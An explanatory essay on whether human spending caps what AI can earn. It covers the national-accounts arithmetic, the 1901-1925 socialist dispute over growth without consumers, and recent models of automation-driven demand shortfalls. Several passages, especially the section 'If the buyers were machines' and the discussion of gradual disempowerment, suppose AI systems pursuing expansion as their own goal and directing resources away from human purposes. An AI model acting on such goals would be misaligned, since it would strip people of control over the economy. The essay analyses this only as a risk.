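# Does human demand limit what AI can earn? The ceiling argument and the case of AI-to-AI markets

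## The argument, the rebuttal and the terms both use

The demand ceiling is the claim that AI as a whole cannot earn more than people spend, now or later, on the things it helps to produce. Long before computers existed, economists were arguing over the more general question of whether production can grow without consumers. AI has revived the argument because software agents can now order goods, hire other agents and pay for computing time. If the claim is right, AI companies' profits ultimately depend on what people can afford, and an economy that replaced its workers without replacing their wages would cut off its own revenue. If it is wrong, AI-run firms could keep buying from one another and growing even as people stopped being customers as well as workers. The extreme case is a closed AI-to-AI market, in which AI-run buyers and sellers use one another's output and never supply a human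 consumer.

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a memo by the investment research firm CitriniResearch, is a recent popular version of the ceiling argument. The firm presented it as a scenario, not a prediction, and wrote it as if from June 2028. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and profits soar, but then sales fall because the dismissed workers were also the customers. The firm writes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. Fortune (2026) reported on the memo a day later and considered its thesis plausible, depending on how much "friction" AI can remove from daily economic life. The argument underlying the memo is older and more careful.

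### Why every sale might trace back to a person

That argument appears in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy* (2016), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He starts with a world of people and no companies. The first company has to sell to people, since there are no other buyers. The second can sell to the first, and a third can sell to the second. However long the chain grows, every firm in it depends on sales to people at the end. Alexander applied the same reasoning to ownership. People must put up the money for the first company, so even when companies invest in companies, humans remain the "stockholders of last resort". He accepted that a rich person could pay to set up a group of firms that served only each other, but could not see why anyone would want to.

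He then doubted most of this. After the sentence about stockholders he added, in brackets, "is this right?" A self-sufficient loop of firms might form by accident, such as one between a maker of steel and a maker of mining robots. Or, if a hundred firms stand between a mine and a shopper and each serves the next one slightly badly, the mine could end up doing something no shopper wants. His real-world example was a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he was not sure which human need that served.

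Another weakness is that the argument concerns how firms began. A company founded to supply bakers can later supply other customers, including ones that are not human. The chain from each sale back to a person also doesn't establish a ceiling by itself, because it doesn't specify how much the firms along it can earn.

Keynes made a stronger version of the argument in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), based on what buyers expect rather than on where firms came from. He held that all demand comes either from consumption now or from providing now for consumption later. A firm builds a factory because it expects to sell what the factory will make, so investors have reason to build factories faster than old ones wear out only if they expect consumption to rise. The more a society has already provided for future consumption, the harder it is to find anything further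 worth providing. Keynes noted that people readily ask what will happen once a government has built all the roads and houses anyone could need, but seldom ask the same about private industry, where he thought demand for new plant would run out sooner. He concluded that capital "is not a self-subsistent entity existing apart from consumption". On this view, a data centre that sells only to other AI firms still depends on expected consumption, because those firms must also expect customers of their own.

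Keynes opened the passage by calling consumption "the sole end and object of all economic activity", which he thought too obvious to need defending. Writers on gradual disempowerment deny this. They use the term for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy in which AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of the decisions. Output could then keep rising while almost all of it went to AI operations, such as vast computing facilities run for purposes of no interest to people.

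Some defenders of the ceiling partly concede the point. Gordon Seidoh Worley, in *The Autofac Era* (2025), expects people to remain indispensable as consumers, but only as long as AI has no motives of its own. He reasons that a mere tool has no preference for being on or off, so the demand has to come from someone else. One reader replied that the wish to expand and control resources would be motive enough to keep an economy running. Another objected that a mass of consumers is unnecessary even now, since rich owners can spend the money on aircraft and palaces, or save it and so invest it. This second reply doesn't threaten the ceiling, because aircraft and palaces for rich people are still human consumption, but it does weaken the common belief that AI firms need many ordinary customers.

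### One delivery, followed through the accounts

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a purchase and what counts as income. Suppose a household pays 100 to have a parcel delivered. The firm that runs the delivery AI pays 60 to a firm whose AI plans the route. The routing firm pays 30 to a company that rents out computing power.

The household's 100 is final demand, which is spending on goods and services that producers don't use up in making other goods within the period. Final demand covers consumption, investment, government purchases and exports minus imports. The payments of 60 and 30 are intermediate demand, which is a producer's spending on things it buys from other producers and uses up in its own production. They are also derived demand, because the routing firm and the computing company have customers only as long as somebody wants parcels. "Intermediate" refers to how statisticians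 classify a purchase and "derived" to why it happens, so a purchase can be one without being the other.

| Firm | Sales | Inputs bought | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Routing | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Computing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | **190** | **90** | **100** |

The three firms have a combined turnover of 190 but create only 100 of income, because turnover counts some money more than once. The computing company's 30 appears in its own sales, again in the routing firm's 60, and a third time in the 100 the household pays. If the routing firm split into two companies that billed each other, turnover would rise but income would stay the same. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis calls this kind of total gross output and describes it as principally a measure of sales. Subtracting the inputs leaves value added, which is what labour and capital earn.

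So far the ceiling holds exactly, because total value added equals what the household spent, however many AI firms stand in between. That amount is the number missing from Alexander's chain.

Now suppose that the computing company's 30 is all profit. Instead of paying it out to its owners, the company keeps it as retained earnings and spends it on newly made servers. This is investment demand, which is spending on machines, buildings and software that will produce later. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts*, the international standard for national accounting, counts a purchase as an intermediate input if production uses it up within the accounting period, and as investment if it serves production for more than a year. The servers have to be new because buying second-hand ones would only transfer existing property between firms. If the manufacturer buys no inputs, its whole 30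 is value added. Total income is now 130, although the household has still spent only 100.

The payments balance if the delivery firm, the routing firm and the server maker pay out 40, 30 and 30 in wages and dividends, which gives people the 100 they spend on deliveries, and the computing company keeps its 30 of profit and spends it on servers. The circle would break if a company kept its profit and bought nothing. Without the order for servers, people would receive 70 and could keep paying 100 only by borrowing or drawing down their savings. Keynes thought something like this had happened in the United States by 1929. After five years of rapid building, firms were setting aside so much for the eventual replacement of plant that it took an enormous volume of new investment to absorb it, and he judged this factor alone "probably sufficient to cause a slump".

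### What the income identity leaves open

With government and foreign trade left out, the general rule behind the example is an identity, true by definition:

*income = value of output = consumption + investment*

Keynes derived it from three totals. Let *A* be all sales, *A₁* the sales that firms make to one another, and *U* the value that firms use up in producing what they sell (he called it user cost). Income is then *A* − *U*, consumption is *A* − *A₁*, and investment is *A₁* − *U*. In the example with servers, *A* is 220, *A₁* is 120 and *U* is 90, so income is 130, consumption is 100 and investment is 30. Sales between firms cancel out, except for the part that leaves somebody with more equipment. The full version in today's statistics, as van de Ven (2022) teaches it, has the same form: output minus intermediate consumption equals final consumption plus investment plus net exports.

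The identity does not imply a ceiling, because it still balances when consumption is zero and income equals investment. Within a single year the ceiling is false, since the example has 130 of income on 100 of human spending. The argument therefore depends on the words "now or later" in the ceiling's definition, and so on whether investment must always be justified by human consumption at some later date.

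The case for yes begins with what an investor buys, which Keynes described as a right to a series of returns that the investor expects to get from selling the asset's output, after deducting running costs. If servers cost 30 and should bring in 11 a year for three years, somebody has to pay the 11. If the routing firm pays it in order to plan more deliveries, the money comes from households and the ceiling still holds, with a delay. But the server manufacturer may pay it instead, and use the computing power to design better servers, which it sells to computing companies. The first investment then depends on a second, whose returns somebody also has to pay. The defender of the ceiling believes that such a chain must eventually reach a human purchase or collapse, while the critic believes it can go on forever, or close into a circle, as long as each round produces enough to pay for the one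 before.

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, an essay from July 2025, asks the critic's question of why companies do not invest more, produce more and sell to each other when consumers fall behind. It answers that investment stops once it no longer earns a return, which both sides can accept. The essay also claims, more speculatively, that human consumption has mattered mainly because it made people more productive (cars raised output by making workers mobile), and that spending on AI could one day have the same effect. If so, human consumption would be only one way of keeping returns up. A few historical examples cannot establish this, but the possibility means that the ceiling argument has to explain why returns must fail without human buyers, which it cannot do just by showing that returns matter.

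Another remark by Keynes complicates matters for both sides. Somebody who saves by skipping dinner today has not ordered anything for next week. Investors therefore have no record of future demand to consult, and they judge future sales largely by present ones. A fall in household spending could deter investment at once, long before machines reached any limit on what they could sell to each other. Investors can also overestimate future sales. If nobody ever rents the servers, the manufacturer has still earned its 30. An investment boom can thus raise AI income above anything people will ever spend on the results, and while it lasts, it looks the same as an economy whose income is no longer limited by consumer spending. The ceiling is therefore best read as a claim about how much AI income can be sustained.

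Definitions can also make the ceiling look firmer than it is. Under the United Nations rules, final consumption satisfies the needs or wants of households or the community, so nothing an AI system buys for itself can qualify. Jan Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), thinks that if AI systems come to own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption. In the delivery example without the servers, if statisticians treated the routing AI as a person and the 30 of computing it runs on as its living expenses, the routing firm's input would become a wage and the AI's spending would become consumption. Measured income would rise from 100 to 130 with no extra parcels or machines. Because relabelling alone can raise the ceiling, the ceiling doesn't show whether production for machines can sustain itself.

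### Three things "AI income" can mean

The phrase "AI income" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the sales revenue of AI services, the profit of the firms that own them, or wealth that an AI system itself keeps and directs.

Sales revenue can exceed human spending even in the simplest case, where 100 from a household became 190 of turnover. Company revenue figures and records of payments between agents measure this kind of income. A closed AI-to-AI market and a long supply chain ending with a human buyer would both be expected to produce a large total, so the total alone cannot be used to tell them apart. Knowing who the last buyer was and where that buyer's money came from helps.

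Profit is part of value added, so total profits cannot exceed consumption plus investment. The ceiling argument applies most directly to this meaning of "earn". Economic models can show whether investment without human consumption could keep earning a return, and national accounts can show how much and for how long real economies have relied on investment. Even a firm ceiling would leave AI a good deal of room to grow. CitriniResearch imagines a company that cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million, and its AI suppliers' revenue quadruples. Labour has long received around 60% of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and AI firms could grow for years by taking over that share before total demand stopped them. But wages also pay for much of consumption, so the ceiling may fall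 as AI earnings rise towards it, unless owners or governments spend in the workers' place.

In the delivery example, AI systems keep and direct no wealth, because firms own everything and people own the firms. National accounts could hardly record such wealth if it existed. The United Nations standard recognises only units that can own assets and incur debts in their own right, and these are either households or legal entities. If an AI agent had its own payment account, statisticians would record its receipts under the person or company behind it. Evidence about such wealth has to come from law and from records of who funds an agent, who can stop it and who collects what is left over. Experiments in which AI agents trade with one another address a narrower question, whether such systems can run a market competently. They provide little evidence about where demand comes from as long as the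 experimenters supply the money and the goals.

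## The dispute of 1901 to 1925 over growth without consumers

Between 1901 and 1925, a small group of socialist economists argued about whether an economy could keep growing while people bought less and less of what it made. They had coal mines and steam engines in mind and did not imagine machines that could place orders, but they were disagreeing about the demand ceiling, and they worked through its arithmetic in detail.

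The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, usually shortened to Tugan, began the dispute. He published his theory in Russian in 1894 and revised it for a German edition, *Studien zur Theorie und Geschichte der Handelskrisen in England* (1901), which is mostly a history of English commercial crises. His main theoretical claim was that capitalist production creates its own market because firms buy from one another. If they buy enough machines, he argued, these purchases can make up for the bread and clothing that people no longer buy.

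This dispute grew out of an early nineteenth-century one over whether an economy can produce too much of everything at once. Jean-Baptiste Say and David Ricardo held that it cannot, because whoever brings goods to market gains the means to buy other goods, a principle that became known as Say's law. If weavers bring more cloth and farmers bring no more corn, cloth becomes cheaper in terms of corn, so too much cloth is the same thing as too little corn. Thomas Malthus and others replied that such a general glut was possible. Tugan thought Say was essentially right, provided that producers divided their efforts among the branches of industry in the right proportions. He thought much of the confusion arose because the classical economists had treated the whole annual product as wages, profit or rent, and so had forgotten the part that replaces machines and materials.

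### Two departments over two years

Tugan put the machines back in by borrowing a method from the second volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*. Marx had divided the economy into two departments. One makes producer goods, such as machines, fuel and raw materials, and the other makes consumer goods, such as food and clothing. The value of each department's output has three parts: the producer goods used up in making it, the workers' wages and the capitalists' profit. Marx could then check whether everything the economy made would be sold.

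The figures below are Tugan's, in millions of any currency. He separated the consumer goods bought by workers from those bought by capitalists. The table combines them because Sweezy found in *The Theory of Capitalist Development* (1970) that two departments are enough for the argument. For simplicity, all machines are assumed to wear out within a year.

| Case | Department | Producer goods used up | Wages | Profit | Output |
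|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | Producer goods | 720 | 360 | 360 | 1,440 |
| | Consumer goods | 720 | 360 | 360 | 1,440 |
| Half of profit saved, year 1 | Producer goods | 840 | 420 | 420 | 1,680 |
| | Consumer goods | 600 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Half of profit saved, year 2 | Producer goods | 980 | 490 | 490 | 1,960 |
| | Consumer goods | 700 | 350 | 350 | 1,400 |

If nobody saves, the economy repeats itself every year. One department makes 1,440 of producer goods, and the two departments together use up that amount. Workers and capitalists together earn 1,440 and spend it on the 1,440 of consumer goods.

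If competition forces the capitalists to spend only half their profit on themselves and put the rest into expansion, the old mix of output would contain too many consumer goods and too few machines, so the mix has to change. Total output in year 1 is still 2,880, but more of it is producer goods. The capitalists buy 360 of the consumer goods with half their profit. The larger workforce of year 2 buys the other 840 with its wages of 490 plus 350. The producer goods go into the same expansion, 980 to one department and 700 to the other. Everything is sold, and the expanded production of year 3 provides the demand for year 2's output.

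Tugan then compared year 2 with the economy that saved nothing. Output of consumer goods had fallen from 1,440 to 1,400, while total output had risen from 2,880 to 3,360. He admitted that this would look absurd to common sense. He also used the figures against John Stuart Mill, who had argued that when capitalists save, workers consume what the capitalists have given up. In the example, the capitalists give up 360 but the workers gain only 120, and the remaining 240 becomes machines and materials.

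Only part of the increase comes from double counting in turnover, because wages and profits together also rise, from 1,440 to 1,680. Income equals consumption plus net investment, and the 1,680 is made up of 1,400 of consumption and 280 of net investment.

All of this depends on the departments growing in the right proportion. The consumer goods department needs 700 of producer goods for year 2, and it can pay for them only if people in the other department want 700 of consumer goods. They do, because the workers there will earn 490 and the capitalists there spend 210. In a slightly shortened form of Sweezy's equation, the condition is

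*c₂ + Δc₂ = v₁ + Δv₁ + k₁*

Here *c₂* is the producer goods that the consumer goods department uses up, *v₁* is wages in the producer goods department, and *k₁* is what that department's capitalists consume. The Δ terms are the additions that capitalists pay for out of saved profit. With the figures for year 1, the equation is 600 + 100 = 420 + 70 + 210.

Tugan did not expect investors to get this right. As Sweezy explains his theory, each capitalist decides where to build without knowing the others' plans, and mistakes stay hidden during a boom because new projects take a long time to finish. When the projects open, some branches turn out to be too large for the rest, and a crisis follows. Tugan therefore expected crises even in growth without consumers, but he claimed that low consumption would not cause them.

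### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Tugan argued that when a machine replaces a worker, the worker's demand for food disappears, but the machine needs coal and lubricating oil. He put wheat for workers, oats for horses and coal for engines in the same category, since a capitalist buys each only because production requires it.

Tugan set out the limiting case in a later Russian edition of his book, which *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (Bukharin, 1925) quotes at length. Machines replace every worker except one, who runs them all to make new machines and consumer goods for the capitalists. The capitalists then also cut their own consumption to expand faster. The economy now produces coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, and each year's production uses up the previous year's output, until the minerals run out. Tugan conceded that this might sound like utter nonsense,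 but insisted that "truth is still truth".

The balance condition permits a producer goods department in which nobody consumes anything. The right-hand side of the equation is then zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too, which means that the department sells no machines to the makers of consumer goods. The two halves of the economy have stopped trading, but this leaves neither with unsold stock.

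Suppose that producing a ton of coal takes 0.4 tons of coal and 0.4 tons of iron, and that producing a ton of iron takes the same. An economy that starts with 100 tons of each can produce 125 tons of each the next year and about 156 the year after. Mines and foundries sell to each other, and no consumer is involved. Growth still depends on the proportions, since an economy with 125 tons of coal but only 100 of iron would leave 25 tons of coal unused. The technology matters even more. If every ton took 0.5 tons of each input, the economy would not grow, and at 0.6 it would shrink. Tugan covered this with a brief proviso that the productive forces must be sufficient for expansion. The mathematician John von Neumann later built that requirement into an exact model of growth.

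The motive for running such an economy is less obvious. Earlier in his book, when discussing barter, Tugan wrote that someone who makes more products without needing any new ones belongs in an asylum. He thought capitalism was different because its managers seek profit and competition forces them to reinvest much of it. Production under slavery and feudalism had at least served the consumption of a ruling class, but he thought that under capitalism even the capitalist becomes to some extent a means of accumulating capital. He called this the fundamental contradiction of the system, so he was not recommending the coal-and-iron economy.

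His fellow socialists still read the theory as a defence of capitalism. If crises came only from bad proportions, trusts and governments might gradually learn to prevent them, and socialists would have less reason to expect a collapse. According to Sweezy, this was a large part of the theory's appeal to reformers in the German Social Democratic Party, and it helps explain why the replies were so angry.

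### Kautsky's shirt

Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, made an arithmetical objection, which Luxemburg reported in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). He pointed out that consumption falls only when a stationary economy begins to grow. Consumption in year 2, the year used in the comparison, was therefore at a temporary low. Tugan's own figures support this. By year 3 the output of consumer goods is 1,633, well above the original 1,440, and from then on everything in the scheme, including consumption, grows by a sixth each year.

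Consumption could keep falling only if capitalists saved an ever larger share of their profit or machines kept displacing workers year after year. Tugan constructed such a scheme, in which the wage bill shrank by a quarter each year. Luxemburg noted that he had to admit how little it resembled reality, since wage bills were growing in every capitalist country. Kautsky's objection therefore refutes the simple example but not the limiting case.

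Kautsky also questioned Tugan's evidence. Tugan had observed that mining and other producer goods industries were gaining ground in all industrial countries, and that ready-to-use goods made up a shrinking part of Britain's exports. He took this as a sign that human consumption was becoming less important. Kautsky replied with the example of a shirt. A peasant household had once grown flax, made the linen and worn it. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of enterprises might contribute to one shirt, including cotton growers and the makers of the rails, engines and wagons that carried the cotton to port. Someone who looked only at an old industrial country would see many rails and few shirts, and might conclude that making rails no longer depended on making shirts.

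Luxemburg thought the shift towards producer goods was real everywhere, not only in the old industrial countries, but she agreed that it proved nothing about consumption. It shows that labour has become more productive, and she expected it to go faster under socialism, where people would produce for human needs. A capitalist buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves, whereas a socialist society would use any machine that saved more labour than it took to build.

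These replies leave Tugan with little evidence that his loop existed in 1901, but they do not show that such a loop is impossible. Kautsky traced the rails to a shirt because that was where they led at the time, and nothing in his argument implies that every chain of production must end with a consumer.

### Luxemburg on paper and purpose

Rosa Luxemburg objected first to Tugan's method. She wrote that his proof consisted entirely of Marx's scheme with different numbers in it, and that such sums could be continued indefinitely on paper. When the English economist John Hobson argued that accumulation without enough consumption must fail, Tugan answered that no surplus appeared in his own diagram, but this did not establish what would happen in a factory.

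She was right about the limits of the method, but a balanced diagram does show that growth with falling consumption is not a contradiction in terms. It cannot show that anybody would make the necessary investments, because Tugan assumed that they would. He treated money only as a medium of exchange and assumed that capitalists would not hoard their savings. Hoarding would break the circle here, just as in the delivery example.

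Luxemburg also tried to show that the scheme breaks down on its own terms. She took a version in which Marx had kept the ratio of producer goods to wages at 5 to 1, and let technical progress raise it to 6, 7 and then 8 to 1. Producer goods now fell short by 16 in the second year, 45 in the third and 88 in the fourth, and equal amounts of consumer goods remained unsold. This happens because capitalists who make consumer goods, such as coats, have their profit in that physical form and cannot turn it into machinery.

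This is a serious objection to a smooth transition. But capitalists who foresaw the change could build fewer coat factories and more lathe factories beforehand. Tugan had said that the mix of output must change for his scheme to work, and that changing it was by no means easy. He then skipped the process and went straight to the result, leaving the gap that Luxemburg found. She did not show that an economy already making mostly machines would run into the same shortage, and in the pure coal-and-iron case there are no coats to be left over.

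Her main question was for whose sake production should grow. She ruled out the workers, because the capitalist regards their consumption as a cost. She also ruled out the capitalists' own enjoyment, because the profit in question is the part they do not consume. That left capitalists who build machines in order to build more machines, which she called a "merry-go-round in thin air". She concluded that a society made up only of capitalists and workers could not accumulate capital without buyers from outside it.

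The question combines two issues, who pays and why they would want to. In Tugan's scheme firms pay one another, and the totals balance. On motive, Luxemburg quoted Marx as saying that industry never produces machines and materials for their own sake, but only because the trades that serve consumers need them. Yet in the same chapter she also quoted him as saying that the immediate purpose of capitalist production is surplus value (roughly, profit), not consumption, which is close to Tugan's position. Quoting Marx therefore does not settle the matter, and the investor's motive remains the weakest part of Tugan's case.

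### Bukharin's flood and his seesaw

Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, criticized both Luxemburg and Tugan. He thought Luxemburg was wrong to call accumulation impossible and Tugan was wrong to treat production as independent of consumption. His first complaint was that Tugan had counted the inputs a machine uses but ignored what it produces. A new machine raises the output of the trade that uses it. Bukharin followed the chain from coal to iron to machines to textile mills, where fewer workers now produce far more linen. Everything may appear to be going well until the linen goes on sale. If nobody can buy it, the mills stop ordering machines, the machine makers stop ordering iron, and production falls all along the chain.

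He added that mines would hire more workers to supply the extra coal and oil for the new machines, and that these workers would want to eat. Growth in producer goods would therefore increase both the demand for consumer goods and their output, so the two departments would remain connected.

This is a convincing description of an economy whose machines end up in textile mills. Tugan would answer that the economy could build fewer mills and put the iron into mines. Bukharin replied that factories make only particular machines for particular purposes. A loom, for example, cannot dig coal. An economy that has spent decades equipping itself to serve shoppers cannot turn into a closed loop by redirecting its orders, because much of its existing plant would be useless in one.

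Bukharin then considered the case in which coal and iron serve only to make more coal and iron. He said such production would have no connection with social consumption, and the last worker's labour would matter as much to the economy as if his bosses had ordered him to spit at the ceiling all day. He also accused Tugan of contradicting himself. Tugan accepted the theory that producer goods get their value from the consumer goods they will become, and on that theory coal that never becomes anything a person can use should be worth nothing.

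None of this shows that the loop would stop, and elsewhere in the same chapter Bukharin's argument supports Tugan. In a closed circle of coal and iron, he wrote, a general glut would be impossible. Too much iron would mean too little coal, so both could not be in surplus at once. A general glut can happen only if the chain ends with consumers, because only then can there be too much of everything relative to what they can buy. The loop's independence from consumers, which he thought made it meaningless, would also protect it from the crisis he expected in the ordinary economy.

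### If the buyers were machines

The critics showed that Tugan's loop would be hard to reach and pointless from a human point of view, but not that it would break down once it was running. With human owners, however, a pointless economy may also fail to run, because an owner who never intends to consume the proceeds, and sees no one else who eventually will, has little reason to keep investing. Competition explains why a firm must reinvest to survive, but people usually want a firm to survive because of what it will one day pay them or their heirs. Although some owners do enjoy growth for its own sake, Tugan needed nearly all of them to prefer it indefinitely.

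This difficulty would disappear, and Luxemburg's question would have an answer, if the buyers were machines that pursued expansion as a goal and controlled their own spending. An AI system that only placed orders for a human owner would not change anything, because the owner could still ask what the orders were for and cancel them.

Bukharin's argument about the extra miners would no longer hold either. He assumed that people would dig the additional coal, and the food they ate connected the two departments. Machines that dug it themselves would need power and spare parts, which other machines could supply. His charge of meaninglessness could still hold, depending on whose purposes count. The loop would be useful to the machines but as meaningless to people as he said, and "Gradual Disempowerment" warns of it for that reason.

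His argument about a flood of linen would still partly apply. Once a loop had its own mines, foundries and power stations, it would have no linen to sell. Before that, it would depend on suppliers that also served human customers. If those customers lost their wages faster than the loop could build its own plant, the suppliers might fail and leave the loop's orders unfilled. Current models of a demand collapse start from a similar concern about workers who are also customers.

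Other conditions apply whoever the buyer is. A loop has to produce more than it uses up and keep its branches in proportion, and it can run only as long as its minerals last. Human owners face a tradeoff between proportion and growth, though the disputants did not put its two sides together. Bukharin argued that if capitalists formed a single trust and planned production jointly, they would have no crises, even if the mass of people consumed very little. But he also expected such a trust to grow slowly, because its purpose would be the capitalists' own consumption and no rival would push it to expand. Competition makes Tugan's owners reinvest, but it also prevents them from coordinating, and a joint plan would remove the pressure to reinvest. Machines that already aimed at expansion could follow a common plan and keep investing without a rival.

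## Models in which weak human demand limits AI income

Tugan and his critics argued over whether an economy could grow without consumers. Economists writing about AI have mostly asked the narrower question of whether an economy that still depends on human customers could lose them by automating their jobs. They describe several ways weak human demand could limit what AI earns. Some involve a slump, while others could occur in a prosperous economy with plenty of work.

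### Income that moves to people who spend less

The simplest mechanism depends on the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of extra income that people spend on consumption. Suppose automation moves $100 of income from workers who spend 90% of any extra income to owners who spend 30%. Workers cut their spending by $90 and owners raise theirs by $30, so consumption falls by $60. Total spending holds steady only if investment rises by $60. If it rises by less, firms sell less, and the people whose income comes from those sales earn less and cut their spending too.

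The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the danger with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to ten owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When nets that fish by themselves are invented, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is now cheap. Once coconut harvesting is automated too, the workers have no work left, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the ten owners want only 200.

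The story relies on satiation, the point at which more of a good is worth little to a buyer. Imas took this part of the argument from the economist Luis Garicano, who used artificial light as his example. Once every room is bright enough, people have little use for more light, even if it costs almost nothing.

Imas then turns the story into a small model. Let *B* be baseline consumption, which people want whatever their income, and let *m* be the average marginal propensity to consume, weighted by who receives the income. If firms produce only what people buy, and nobody invests, output is

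*Y = B / (1 − m)*

Workers initially receive 60% of income and spend 90% of any extra income, while owners spend 20% of theirs. That makes *m* 0.62, and with a baseline of 38, output is 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5%, which lowers *m* to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but because of satiation the baseline rises only to about 40. Output drops to about 52, even though the economy can now produce more than ever.

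This result depends heavily on satiation. With the same loss of wages, output would have stayed at 100 if cheaper goods had raised the baseline to 76.5 instead of 40. If they had raised it above 80, output would have grown even with workers earning nothing.

The treatment of investment matters just as much. In this first version, the owners' savings are not invested. Imas adds a second version in which investment starts at 15% of output. To keep output at 100 after the loss of wages, investment would have to exceed half of output, which he considers unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Output instead falls to about 37, roughly the result if investment stays at 15% of output as output shrinks. Normally interest rates would fall until firms borrowed the extra savings, so he has to assume that rates reach a floor first. In both versions, AI systems buy nothing and firms invest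 only if they expect to sell to people, so the model cannot be used to test whether AI systems could replace human customers.

He answers the question in his title with "Probably not." He expects people to keep some jobs for a long time, and governments to act before output shrinks. He also doubts that people's wants can be fully satisfied, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and rich owners might spend heavily on life extension or AI companions. New products would also give savers something to invest in. Weak demand would then slow growth but not reverse it. One reader added that somebody has to build the automatic coconut harvester, so wages will not disappear until machines do that job too.

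Laurence Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, also asks who will be able to buy what robots produce. In his model the problem is too little saving, whereas in Imas's it is too much. He developed the model with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs in the paper "Robots Are Us". In the model, people work when young, live on their savings when old and leave nothing to their children. The young either write software or do work that only humans can do, such as saying prayers.

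When a technical advance makes software last longer, programmers' pay rises at first. Old code then accumulates, and new programmers must compete with the work of earlier ones. Their wages fall, and so do wages in the other occupation as programmers move into it. Young people then have less to save, and because their savings fund the economy's machines and buildings, the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation that Imas reports, national income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below its starting level, with 65% less capital and wages 25% lower. With a much higher saving rate, the same advance leaves people permanently better off.

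In Kotlikoff's model, all saving becomes investment and firms have no trouble finding customers. Output is limited because new capital can come only from young people's pay. AI systems can't save or buy, and elderly owners spend their capital before they die. Firms that reinvested their profits in machines would escape this limit even if wages collapsed. Imas points out that his own model supports giving income to people who will spend it, while Kotlikoff's supports giving it to people who will save it. He favours a public investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend, because it could do some of each.

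### Why firms might automate away their own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain in *The AI Layoff Trap* why firms may keep laying off workers even if they can see that they will lose customers as a result. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but most of the lost sales fall on its competitors.

Their model has *N* identical firms in one sector. A worker costs *w* and an AI system that does the same job costs *c*, so automating the job saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the sector's product, and those who lose their jobs recover a share *η* of their old pay from new work or benefits. Each automated job therefore reduces the sector's sales by

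*ℓ = λ(1 − η)w*

All the firms sell the same amount at the same price, so each bears *ℓ/N* of the loss, including the firm that caused it.

In an invented example of the trap, two firms each pay one worker 100, and AI can do either job for 30, saving 70. Each worker spends 90 in the sector, split equally between the two firms, and finds no other income if dismissed. Each automated job therefore reduces each firm's sales by 45. The table gives the change in profit for firm A, then for firm B.

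| | B keeps its worker | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its worker** | 0, 0 | −45, +25 |
| **A automates** | +25, −45 | −20, −20 |

Firm A is 25 better off if it automates, whatever firm B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore automate, which leaves each 20 worse off than if neither had. Knowing this in advance would not help them, and neither would promising not to automate, because each firm would still gain by breaking the promise.

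In the full model, each further job is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop before replacing everyone. If *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows, each firm automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the fraction that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector and dismissed workers recover 30% of their pay. With many competing firms, the sector then automates twice as much as would maximise its profit. A monopolist would automate the profit-maximising fraction, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

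A universal basic income would raise all firms' sales without changing their incentive to automate. In the model, the remedy that works is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose. If dismissed workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think past experience makes this unlikely, and they present the trap as a structural weakness, not as something already happening. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, since cheaper production normally raises profits.

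The model covers one period, includes no investment, and treats purchases from outside the sector as a fixed sum. The outside buyers could include AI systems, but their purchases would not grow as automation spread, so they could not replace the lost customers.

The result depends heavily on where the money goes after it leaves the workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their profits in the sector and find that this reduces excess automation without ending it. In the example, even owners who spent the whole 70 they saved would not replace the 90 that the worker used to spend. But the other 30 of the old wage went to the AI supplier, and if the supplier also spent it in the sector, the lost sales would be fully covered. The trap therefore requires income to leave the sector and not come back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many sectors would show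 a bigger problem, because a dismissed worker buys less of everything. That is true, but such a model would also have to include what owners and AI suppliers buy elsewhere, since those purchases are income for somebody.

The paper is also about the profits of firms that use AI, which can fall while AI companies prosper. If the two firms in the table buy from an outside supplier, the supplier's revenue rises from 0 to 60 when both automate, while the two firms together lose 40. The demand ceiling would limit the supplier's income only later, when its customers could no longer afford to pay it or had no workers left to replace.

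### AI work that becomes too cheap to earn much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per job than a person would. The extra output doesn't increase the sector's revenue, because revenue is whatever people spend, and the price falls in proportion. Each firm still wants the better AI to take sales from the others. AI suppliers could face the same problem. If several companies offer AI of similar quality, each can win customers by charging a little less, until the price is close to the cost of running the system. Use may then grow very fast while profits stay small.

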